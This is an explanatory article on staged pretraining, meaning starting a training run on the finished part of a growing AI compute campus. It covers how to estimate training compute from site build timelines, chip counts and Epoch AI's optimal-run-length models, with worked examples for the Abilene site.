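# Staged pretraining on partly built compute clusters, and how to infer training compute from outside evidence

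## What staged pretraining is and what an outsider tries to measure

Pretraining is the long first phase of making a large AI model. The model predicts a very large body of text and other data piece by piece, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on AI models and hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

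A developer does that much arithmetic by spreading the run over a cluster, a large set of AI chips on one fast network that all work on the same job. Each chip handles its share of a batch, the chips exchange results, and the next step begins. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites are now mostly campuses of many buildings, where chips are installed one building at a time over a year or more.

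Staged pretraining means starting a training run on the finished part of a compute cluster while the rest is still being built. "Staged" here refers to hardware that arrives in stages, not to changes in the training data partway through a run.

### How a site comes into use

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. The definition does not require a network between the buildings. This matters for training because a run can only use chips that are networked together, so a campus with a million chips may be one cluster or several.

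Each standard Nvidia rack inside the buildings holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the heat out of the racks, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Once the shell is finished, the building still needs a power supply, cooling equipment, racks, network cabling and a period of testing before it can operate. In its data on build times, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between a completed roof and first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

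Crews and equipment move through these steps one group of buildings at a time. At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon builds for the developer Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings as working in June 2025, four more in December and another five in March 2026. Power can also arrive in steps. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a 200-megawatt substation could power the first two buildings while a much larger one was under construction, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Working buildings can also go offline temporarily. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* relays reporting by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

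Power is also the usual measure of a site's size, but it can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, power conversion and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets facility power by default at 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else. Abilene can therefore be described as a 1.2-gigawatt site by facility power or an 824-megawatt site by IT power. Some company documents use a third, narrower figure. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives the first cluster at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the AI servers alone and puts IT power at 239 megawatts.

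When Epoch AI launched its database of sites in November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. Several of the dates behind that range were still projections, and the one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. A year later, the range can be checked against three of the sites. The first two date columns below come from Epoch's pages on each site, and the gigawatt dates come from multiplying Epoch's IT power figures by the ratios just given.

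| Site | Land clearing | First part working | 1 GW facility power | First part to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | by June 2026 | up to 8 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2026 (estimate) | 13 months |

Going from bare ground to a gigawatt took about 25 months at New Carlisle and about 29 at Abilene. Colossus 2, which started with an existing building, took at most 16. Cleanview's own satellite analysis also indicates that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March 2026. Two years is therefore a reasonable central estimate, though fast builders take considerably less. All three sites were two to four months later than Epoch had forecast in November 2025, so projected dates used in an estimate may be too early. Build times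 also depend on when the count starts. Cleanview gives 12 months for the first two Abilene buildings because it counts from the first vertical construction, while Epoch counts from land clearing and gets 16 months for the first building.

The last column matters most for staged pretraining. For most of a year, sometimes longer, the owner has a large working cluster while waiting for a much larger one.

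### What a developer can do with part of a site

A developer with a partly built cluster can wait until the whole cluster works and then start pretraining on all of it. It can also start sooner, with either a first-phase run, which uses only the first finished part from start to end, or a growing run, which starts on that part and adds chips as more buildings open. Both count as staged pretraining. To add chips to a growing run, the developer can stop it at a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, and resume from there on the larger set. Finally, the developer can keep pretraining off the site for now and use the chips for inference (answering customers' queries), experiments, or the training that follows pretraining, or rent them out.

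In practice these options overlap. Epoch puts the capital cost of the first cluster at Colossus 2 at $9.1 billion, and hardly anyone would leave equipment that expensive idle for eight months, so a developer who delays a big run will nearly always use the early buildings for other work. That work can include other companies' projects. Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, alongside SpaceXAI. A developer can also finish a first-phase run and then start a new, larger run on the full site. The best choice depends largely on how long a pretraining run should last.

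What counts as "the whole site" can also change. Amazon filed for an air permit in May 2026 that covers fourteen more buildings at New Carlisle, which Epoch expects to be operating in March 2028. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the expansion, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) recounts, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 megawatts. An outsider therefore has to work out which phase a developer is waiting for when it waits for a site to be completed.

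### The arithmetic

The training compute of a run on a fixed set of chips is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because parts fail.

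Take a single H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the common yardstick. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 1e15 FLOP per second. Assume 40% utilisation and a month of 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds:

1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6e6 s ≈ 1e21 FLOP

One H100 does about 1e21 FLOP per month. A commenter called romeo gave this figure in a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong. The figure makes many estimates simple enough to do in one's head. At that rate, one H100 would need some 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch believes xAI used would need five months.

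This calculation assumes 16-bit numbers. Chips can also store each number in fewer bits, which makes the number coarser and the arithmetic faster. With 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak roughly doubles to 1.979e15 FLOP per second, and the rule of thumb becomes 2e21 FLOP per month if utilisation stays at 40%. Utilisation may fall, since a chip that calculates faster can spend more of its time waiting for data. Epoch states in its methodology that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Vladimir_Nesov puts Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 3e26 FLOP each, "or twice that in FP8" (the 8-bit format). Unless a developer discloses the format, an estimate of training compute is uncertain by a factor of two, whatever else is known about the site.

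Few new sites contain H100s, so Epoch converts other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing their combined peak 8-bit speed by 1.979e15 operations per second. The 110,000 Blackwell chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 equal 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. The 1e21 rule also applies to H100e for chips that, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit.

The conversion is only as accurate as the chip count, and chip counts are often unclear. Nvidia's "GB200" is a board with two Blackwell chips and an ordinary processor, while "GB200 NVL72" is a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Crusoe, the company that builds Abilene, wrote of up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, which would literally be 3.6 million chips. Vladimir_Nesov concluded from the buildings' power supply that Crusoe could only have meant 50,000 chips, and Epoch reads such phrases the same way. In the same thread,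 romeo first counted two chips per board and took 100,000 GB200s to equal 500,000 H100s, whereas counting one chip per GB200 gives 250,000.

Power alone does not determine a site's computing capacity either, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. On Epoch's latest list, New Carlisle has the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts against 946 at Colossus 2, but its Amazon Trainium2 chips add up to only 818,000 H100e, compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2.

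A developer might train on a fraction of a site because even that can supply enough compute for a large model. Under the 16-bit rule, the first cluster at Colossus 2 could do about 2.8e26 FLOP in a month, and would match Grok 4's total training compute in less than two months. By June 2026 the site had four times that capacity. These estimates assume that every chip works on one run.

### Why outsiders have to infer

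Developers of the leading closed models, whose weights are not public, rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023 and has a compute figure for 44 of them. Some of the available figures are weak. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus among models above 1e25 FLOP, but it imputed the model's compute from benchmark scores and labels the estimate "low-precision". The EU AI Act uses the 1e25 threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and forecasters want compute figures because training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do.

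There is even less public information for 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release, while estimating that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. Most likely, larger runs have taken place and no outsider can give a firm figure for their compute. People on forums guess somewhat above 1e27 FLOP for closed models of 2026, but no developer has disclosed anything that supports these guesses.

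*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, which is presumably also why compute figures stay private. Outsiders can't simply convert perplexity into FLOP, because better methods and data lower it at the same compute, and models that split text into different units get different scores.

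An outsider also has to specify which compute they are estimating. When Epoch AI compares the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, it counts only each model's final training run, not the earlier experiments. GPT-5 used less compute by that measure, though its total development compute was probably higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents company-wide estimates of the largest developers' capacity for research, training and inference together, so its totals don't show how much compute any single run used.

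Outsiders can see a site's land, roofs, chillers and substations, and the paperwork around them. A forecaster can use this evidence to build a capacity timeline, a dated list of how much computing capacity was working at the site. The timeline's errors are tolerable. Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Outsiders have no such evidence of when a training run started, how long it lasted or what share of the chips it used, and Epoch often doesn't even know which company is using a site.

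## Choosing when to start: the case for waiting and the case for an early start

Starting a run early gives a developer more weeks of training before a given release date, while waiting gives it better chips, more money to spend on them and better training methods. Outsiders rarely learn when a run began, so it helps to know what start date would make sense for the developer. In Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) built a simple model of this choice, including a version for runs that gain chips along the way. In May 2026 they added the case in which a run gains chips while training methods also improve.

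### A fixed deadline and steadily improving chips

In the simplest version, the developer has a fixed sum of money and a date T by which training must end. On some earlier date S it spends all the money on chips, and it trains on those chips until T. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a constant rate g_H:

H(S) = H₀ · e^(g_H · S)

The compute of the whole run, per dollar, is that speed multiplied by the time the chips work:

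F = H(S) · (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) and lowers T − S. Setting the derivative of their product with respect to S to zero gives H(S) · [g_H · (T − S) − 1] = 0, so the best run length, L = T − S, is 1/g_H.

Considering a one-month delay gives the same result. Sevilla and colleagues put g_H at 0.281 per year, so performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. Waiting a month then buys chips with about 2.3% more performance per dollar, but it also shortens the run by a month. That month is 1.7% of a five-year run, so waiting increases the total compute, but it is 8.3% of a one-year run, so waiting reduces it. The gain and loss are equal for a run of 1/0.281 = 3.55 years.

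No developer trains a language model for three and a half years, partly because budgets grow and methods improve while a developer waits. The first version of the timing model leaves out both factors.

### Growing budgets and better methods

When the article appeared, the compute used in large training runs was growing at a rate of 1.31 per year, far faster than chips were improving. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to rising spending, which implies a spending growth rate g_I of 1.03, or a factor of about 2.8 each year. If a developer that waits can spend the larger budget, g_I is added to the hardware growth rate g_H, and the best training length falls to 1/(g_H + g_I) = 0.76 years, or 9.1 months.

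Algorithmic progress also favors a later start, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year and each FLOP therefore achieves more. The 2022 estimate used a 44-fold gain over seven years, measured on computer vision, which gives a rate g_S of 0.541. With all three rates in the denominator, the best run lasts 1/1.85 = 0.54 years, or 6.5 months. (The article's summary still gives "less than 3 months" for this case, left over from an error corrected in 2023.) With better chips and methods but no budget growth, the best run lasts 14.6 months, which is the basis for the article's headline claim that runs will last less than 14 to 15 months.

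### When chips can join a run in progress

All of these versions assume that the developer trains only on the chips it bought at the start. In a growing run, money that comes in later buys chips that still contribute. If I(t) is the money available up to date t, and I′(t) is the rate at which new money arrives, the compute of the run becomes:

F = H(S) · I(S) · (T − S) + ∫ H(u) · I′(u) · (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

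The first term is the work done by the initial chips. The second is the work done by chips bought later. Money that arrives on each later date u buys chips at that day's price, and those chips run for the remaining time T − u.

Moving the start date now changes both terms. The derivative of the first is H(S) · I(S) · [(g_H + g_I) · L − 1], and that of the second is −H(S) · I(S) · g_I · L, because a later start moves some of the incoming money from the second term to the first. The g_I parts cancel when the derivatives are added, and the sum is zero when g_H · L = 1, so the best length is again 3.55 years.

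Budget growth gives a developer no reason to wait. Suppose it receives $100 million on 1 March. If it started training in January, it spends the money on 1 March and runs the new chips until the deadline. If it waits until 1 March to start, it buys the same chips on the same day and runs them for just as long. Waiting only improves the chips it can buy with money it already had in January.

A developer can add chips during a run, but it can't easily replace the training recipe, meaning the model's design and the methods for training it. Sevilla and colleagues therefore assume that the recipe stays as it was on the first day. They multiply the entire sum, including the work of chips that arrive later, by the quality of the methods at the start, A(S), which grows at the rate g_S. The best length then solves this equation:

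(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) · g_H · L + (g_S · g_I/(g_I + g_H)²) · (e^((g_I + g_H) · L) − 1) = 1

No formula gives L directly, but you can check a proposed value by substituting it into the equation. With the 2022 rates, the equation is 0.397 · L + 0.324 · (e^(1.311 · L) − 1) = 1. The amended article gives L as 10.2 months, or 0.849 years. At that value the two terms are 0.337 and 0.663, which add up to 1.

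Budget growth again affects the best run length, though for a different reason. If spending rises quickly, much of a run's compute comes from chips that arrive late and have to use an old training recipe. Being able to add chips still favours an early start. The best run lasts 10.2 months if the developer can add chips and 6.5 months if it can't, so a run that adds chips should begin almost four months earlier for the same deadline.

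### The rates since 2022

In 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation with algorithmic progress of 3x a year (2x to 6x) and hardware progress of 1.35x (1.25x to 1.47x). The model uses the natural logarithms of these factors, 1.099 and 0.300, as continuous rates. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/1.399 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

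The update leaves out budget growth on the grounds that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The 2026 equation shows that this is correct only if methods don't improve or the developer can update its recipe. Otherwise, the calculation should include spending growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5x a year, a rate of 1.253. With that figure and the 2025 rates, the equation becomes 0.512 · L + 0.571 · (e^(1.553 · L) − 1) = 1, and the best run length is 0.53 years, or 6.4 months.

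The table shows how much each assumption changes the result. In the last column, only 8.6 months is Epoch's own figure. The others come from putting the 2025 rates and 3.5x spending growth into the same formulas.

| What improves over time | Chips added during the run | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 42.6 months | 40.0 months |
| Chips, budget | No | 9.1 months | 7.7 months |
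| Chips, budget | Yes | 42.6 months | 40.0 months |
| Chips, methods | No | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Chips, budget, methods | No | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chips, budget, methods | Yes | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |

Epoch AI now estimates that hardware performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (36% to 66%), which would shorten the 6.4 months only slightly, to 6.1.

The rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. At 2x a year the best growing run lasts 8.3 months, and at 6x it lasts 4.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same 2x to 6x range from a 2024 study, but other estimates are far higher. An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x, the best run would last 3.8 months. At the rate suggested in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×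 per Year*, it would last 2.4 months.

These high estimates probably overstate what a developer gains by delaying pretraining. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and a developer trying to surpass existing models can't count on the same gain. The newsletter's 10x includes improvements in post-training, which a developer can apply no matter when pretraining began. Its author also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, and a developer can switch to better data partway through a run.

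*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. It traces 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute the larger the run is. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from training at a larger scale, and a developer that waited with the same number of chips would not get it. The finding isn't conclusive, because it depends on extrapolating from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Still, 2x or 3x a year seems a safer assumption for the value of waiting than 10x. At 2x or 3x, the best growing run lasts about six to eight months.

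### When the first chips are already in place

In Epoch's equation, the developer can still postpone its first purchase to get better chips. At a half-built site, the first building's chips have already arrived, and waiting won't make them faster. The only remaining reason to delay, at least within the model, is to get better methods.

If C(t) is the site's capacity at date t, delaying the start date S by one day loses a day of compute at capacity C(S) but makes the rest of the run slightly more efficient, at a rate g_S. Waiting is worthwhile as long as g_S times the run's total compute is greater than C(S). If capacity is constant, the best run length is 1/g_S, or 10.9 months when efficiency grows 3x a year. If capacity grows at a rate k, the best length is ln(1 + k/g_S)/k.

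Colossus 2 grew fourfold in at most eight months, which makes k about 2.1 per year and the best run length about six months. A run of that length would start with roughly a third of the chips that will be working at the deadline. On these assumptions, a developer with a release date in mind would usually be wrong to wait for the last building of a fast-growing site, or to start on the first day if the deadline is a year away.

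### How much a poor start date costs

Effective compute falls slowly as the length of a run moves away from the optimum. With the 2025 rates and added chips, a three-month run yields about 81% of the effective compute of the ideal 6.4-month run, and a twelve-month run yields about 80%, after counting the better methods available to a later start. Almost any length in between loses less than a fifth. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so developers make up a loss of that size in under two months. They could therefore easily choose a start date for reasons unrelated to compute.

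### How long runs have lasted

Published training runs are much shorter than the longest durations the model produces. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year (1.3x to 1.5x) among 38 frontier language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The growth rate depends on the sample. Epoch AI's analysis of notable models of all kinds since 2010 gives 1.2x a year, and its breakdown of compute growth by component gives 1.53x.

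The individual figures suggest that growth in training time had stalled among the largest models. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-4 took 95 days, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100, Llama 3.1 405B 89 and Grok 3 90, although these models came out over almost two years and Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. Most of the growth came earlier, with GPT-3 taking 15 days in 2020 and Google's PaLM taking 64 in 2022. If training times grew 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025, they would not reach 8.6 months until the spring of 2028.

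Some runs on the list were longer. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133, but both used far less compute than the leading models of their time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* states that runs rarely exceed six months in practice, because no developer wants to release a model that is already out of date. The lengths of the largest 2026 runs are not public.

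### Do developers choose this way?

In spring 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch researchers, tested the model against past runs. Their LessWrong post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, starts with 746 runs from Epoch's data, of which only 95 had a training time and the other necessary information.

The students first compared the longest run in their data, which took 4,320 hours (six months), with the limits the model predicted. With the estimate of algorithmic progress current at the time, the limit was 5.4 months if chips, budgets and methods all improved, 9.1 months if only chips and budgets did, 10.0 months if only chips and methods did, and 42.6 months if only chips did. The run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit. Epoch AI's later list includes a longer run, OpenAI Five at 296 days, which also exceeds the 9.1-month limit. However,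 OpenAI Five learned to play a video game, so its training time is weak evidence about language model pretraining.

The model was worse at describing what developers did. If developers had weighed longer runs against better chips, they would generally have used recent chips, and the longer runs in any given year would have used less cost-efficient ones. Instead, the students found that the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old, giving up about half the performance per dollar. Run length and chip quality were unrelated in every year except 2016, for which there were only four runs. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past.

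That conclusion is convincing for the runs in the sample, but those runs are a poor guide for a company filling a new gigawatt site. The students got nearly the same result when they repeated the test on larger runs, but their cut-off was 1e20 FLOP, about a five-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. A small group that trains on whatever chips it has faces a different decision from a company that buys hundreds of thousands of the latest chips.

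Two of the post's theoretical objections also apply to large developers. The model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although the owner can keep using them or rent them out afterwards. It also assumes that chips improve smoothly, while new generations come out only every year or two. Epoch AI's price data show uneven improvement, with performance per dollar growing at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at close to 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. In the second quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on the newer GB300 bought about a third more performance than one spent on the GB200. A developer choosing between them gained by waiting for the GB300 only if the delay took up less than a quarter of the time left before its deadline.

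Sevilla replied under the post that the argument still makes "a compelling upper bound", though he agreed that other factors affect the decision. As he understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. He expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and methods keep improving at their recent pace. Treating the model's result as an upper bound seems right. The model makes a two-year pretraining run very unlikely, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a particular run took three months or seven.

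### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is perhaps competition. It treats the deadline as fixed, but in practice a developer can move it, and each month of delay gives rivals time to release something better. Epoch AI describes a related problem for companies with little compute. Even if they learned a rival's methods on the day of a release, they would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would pull further ahead in the meantime. Sevilla and colleagues defend the fixed deadline by imagining many developers that start at different times. In any given quarter, the developer whose run length was closest to the optimum will release the model with the most compute. This is a sound argument about which model will be largest, but a company may prefer to release a smaller one three months earlier.

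The model also leaves out the cost of idle chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the H800, a version of the H100. At that price, 100,000 idle chips waste $108 million to $216 million a month. A developer with nothing else to run in a finished building would have a strong reason to begin pretraining at once.

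A developer that delays a pretraining run usually has plenty of other work for its chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Some of these experiments produce the better methods that make waiting worthwhile, so a developer that fills its only new building with a pretraining run may slow its algorithmic progress.

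Serving users also takes chips, though a site's first building may be less useful for this than the later ones. Nesov points out that the first batch of a new generation of hardware is too small to serve a larger flagship model to everyone, so he argues that it makes sense to train the next model on it and serve that model once more of the hardware is ready. He is referring to reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, so a busy first building is only weak evidence of a pretraining run. When chips are short everywhere, a large run may have to wait past its ideal start date. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the recent pause in the growth of pretraining partly to such a shortage and to the time it takes to build data centers. It also points to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, which gave developers another use for their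 chips.

New hardware is also least reliable when it has just arrived. Imbue, which set up its own cluster to train a 70-billion-parameter model, reports that one slightly faulty connection among more than 12,000 could slow the entire run. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for its OPT model, which shows that failures kept the team from training on 128 machines for more than one or two days at a stretch. In the first weeks, a new building may deliver much less compute than its chip count suggests, so an early start gains less than the formulas imply. Shorter jobs suit that period better because a failure sets them back less.

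Waiting also has a technical drawback. In the model, training on twice as many chips for half the time counts as the same run, but real clusters become less efficient as they grow. *Efficient Hardware Scaling and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Training of Language Models* tested up to 2,048 H100s and found that adding chips quickly brought diminishing returns. A developer that waits for the whole site and then trains briefly on all of it would lose some of the extra capacity to communication between chips.

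Sevilla and colleagues expect their model to fail for a developer that rents chips and needs only a small part of the capacity for rent. Such a developer can wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. OpenAI at Abilene and Anthropic at New Carlisle hardly fit this description. Neither company owns its site, but there is no comparable pool of spare chips to rent for a few weeks, so each depends on how quickly its buildings open, much as an owner would.

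## Calculating the compute of a run on a growing site

On a growing site the number of chips changes during a run, so a forecaster has to multiply the capacity in each period by the length of that period and add up the results. On a graph of capacity against time, the sum is the area under the line between the start and the end of the run. If C(t) is the site's capacity in H100e at date t, a run from date S to date T has:

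training compute = peak speed per H100e × utilisation × ∫ C(t) dt, with t running from S to T

The integral is easiest to handle in H100e-months. One H100e-month is the work one H100-equivalent does in 30 days, or about 1e21 FLOP under the 16-bit rule of thumb. If utilisation changes as the cluster grows, it belongs inside the integral.

### Abilene's capacity timeline

OpenAI's site at Abilene is a convenient example because its eight buildings have the same IT power and opened in only five steps. The hypothetical runs below show how the arithmetic works and don't reconstruct anything OpenAI did.

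The first three columns of the table follow Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Working from | Buildings | Capacity (H100e) | Days to next step | H100e-months in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Sept 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 89 | 377,000 |
| 24 Dec 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 150 | 1,275,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 110 | 1,866,000 |
| 10 Sept 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 52 | 1,324,000 |
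| 1 Nov 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | | |

In the timeline, each building contributes nothing before its date and its full capacity from then on. But crews install racks over weeks, and some racks may start working before that date. If the racks in buildings 3 and 4 had come online evenly over the two months before 23 May, the site could have done about 250,000 more H100e-months of computing by then.

Later periods contribute much more compute than their length suggests. Six buildings could do slightly more computing in the 52 days from 10 September than two buildings did in the 150 days from 24 December.

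### Three start dates and one deadline

Suppose that pretraining has to end on 10 September 2026 and that the run always takes every working chip on the site. Buildings 5 and 6 open on the last day, so they add nothing. A run that starts on 26 September 2025 collects the first three periods, a run that starts on 24 December collects two, and a run that starts on 23 May collects one:

- September start: 3.52 million H100e-months, or 3.5e27 FLOP, in 349 days
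- December start: 3.14 million H100e-months, or 3.1e27 FLOP, in 260 days
- May start: 1.87 million H100e-months, or 1.9e27 FLOP, in 110 days

Even the May run would have nearly four times the training compute of Grok 4. Training with 8-bit numbers could double all three totals without changing how they compare.

Starting the run in September instead of December makes it a third longer but adds only 12% to its compute, because just one building is running in the extra three months. That building still contributes 3.8e26 FLOP in that time, three quarters of Grok 4's total. A developer could therefore spend the autumn on a complete first-phase run, finish it by Christmas, and then start the bigger run on two buildings with very little loss of compute.

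The end date matters more than the start date. The last 110 days supply 59% of the December run's compute. Ending that run a month earlier would have reduced its total by 16%, while starting it a month later would have reduced it by 8%. For a run that began in September, starting a month later would have reduced the total by less than 4%. A forecaster who knows when a run ended can therefore estimate its compute from a rough start date, provided the run began while the site was small.

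### Discounting for an older recipe

An earlier start always gives more raw FLOP, but it also commits the developer to an older training recipe if, as Sevilla and colleagues assume, the recipe stays fixed from the first day. A fair comparison of the three runs therefore divides the compute of each earlier run by the improvement in methods between its start and 23 May. The December run starts 150 days, or 0.41 years, before the May run. If methods improve 3x a year, they improve by a factor of 3^0.41 = 1.57 in that time, so the December run's 3.14e27 FLOP are equivalent to 2.00e27 FLOP with May's methods.

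| Start | Raw compute | Worth at 2x a year | Worth at 3x a year | Worth at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Sept 2025 | 3.52e27 | 2.23e27 | 1.71e27 | 1.09e27 |
| 24 Dec 2025 | 3.14e27 | 2.36e27 | 2.00e27 | 1.50e27 |
| 23 May 2026 | 1.87e27 | 1.87e27 | 1.87e27 | 1.87e27 |

If methods improve 3x a year, the December start beats the May start by 7%. At 2x, it wins by 27%, but at 6x, waiting until May wins by 24%. The September start is not the best at any of these rates, and at 3x it comes last despite having the most raw compute. It would beat the December start only if methods improved by less than about 1.6x a year.

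A developer could also start between two openings. As before, waiting is better than starting while the rate of progress times the compute still to come exceeds the working capacity. On 24 December, the compute still to come by the deadline is 258,000 H100e-years. Progress of 3x a year is a rate of 1.10 per year, so the product is about 284,000 H100e, which exceeds the 255,000 H100e then working. The product falls to 255,000 around 30 January, so that is the best start date, though it is only 0.6% better than 24 December.

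At 2x a year the best start date is 24 December, and it stays the best for any rate between about 1.6x and 2.7x. At 6x the best date is 23 May, which holds between about 5.3x and 28x. Both dates coincide with openings. Each opening doubles the capacity that a further delay would waste, so in this model the day a large block of chips starts working is a natural day to begin a run.

### Why the answer depends on the rate of progress

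The December run has 1.68 times as much raw compute as the May run, so waiting until May is worthwhile only if the recipe available then is at least 1.68 times as efficient. That gain is equivalent to algorithmic progress of 3.55x per year. The 2x to 6x range that Epoch AI uses for algorithmic progress includes values above and below this break-even rate, as do the individual estimates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The central rate would put December ahead by 15%. However, Tadepalli's main estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to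 put 179 models on a single capability scale, and finds faster progress than earlier work had. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the paper's main result as 6x a year, and two alternative methods give 10x and 20x. At any of these three rates, the developer should wait until May.

According to the same newsletter, the estimates differ so much because few models have the data needed to measure progress. A researcher needs each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of capability that stays useful for years, but developers often don't disclose the compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy. Drawing a trend through the few remaining models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies a fivefold gain in compute efficiency every month, or a more than 200-million-fold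 gain in a year.

Statistical models smooth out such cases but add their own assumptions. The newsletter's author acknowledges that one of his papers assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Comparing individual models doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test for the same training compute. The newsletter converts this improvement into progress of 2x to 5x a year, and the break-even rate lies in the middle of that range.

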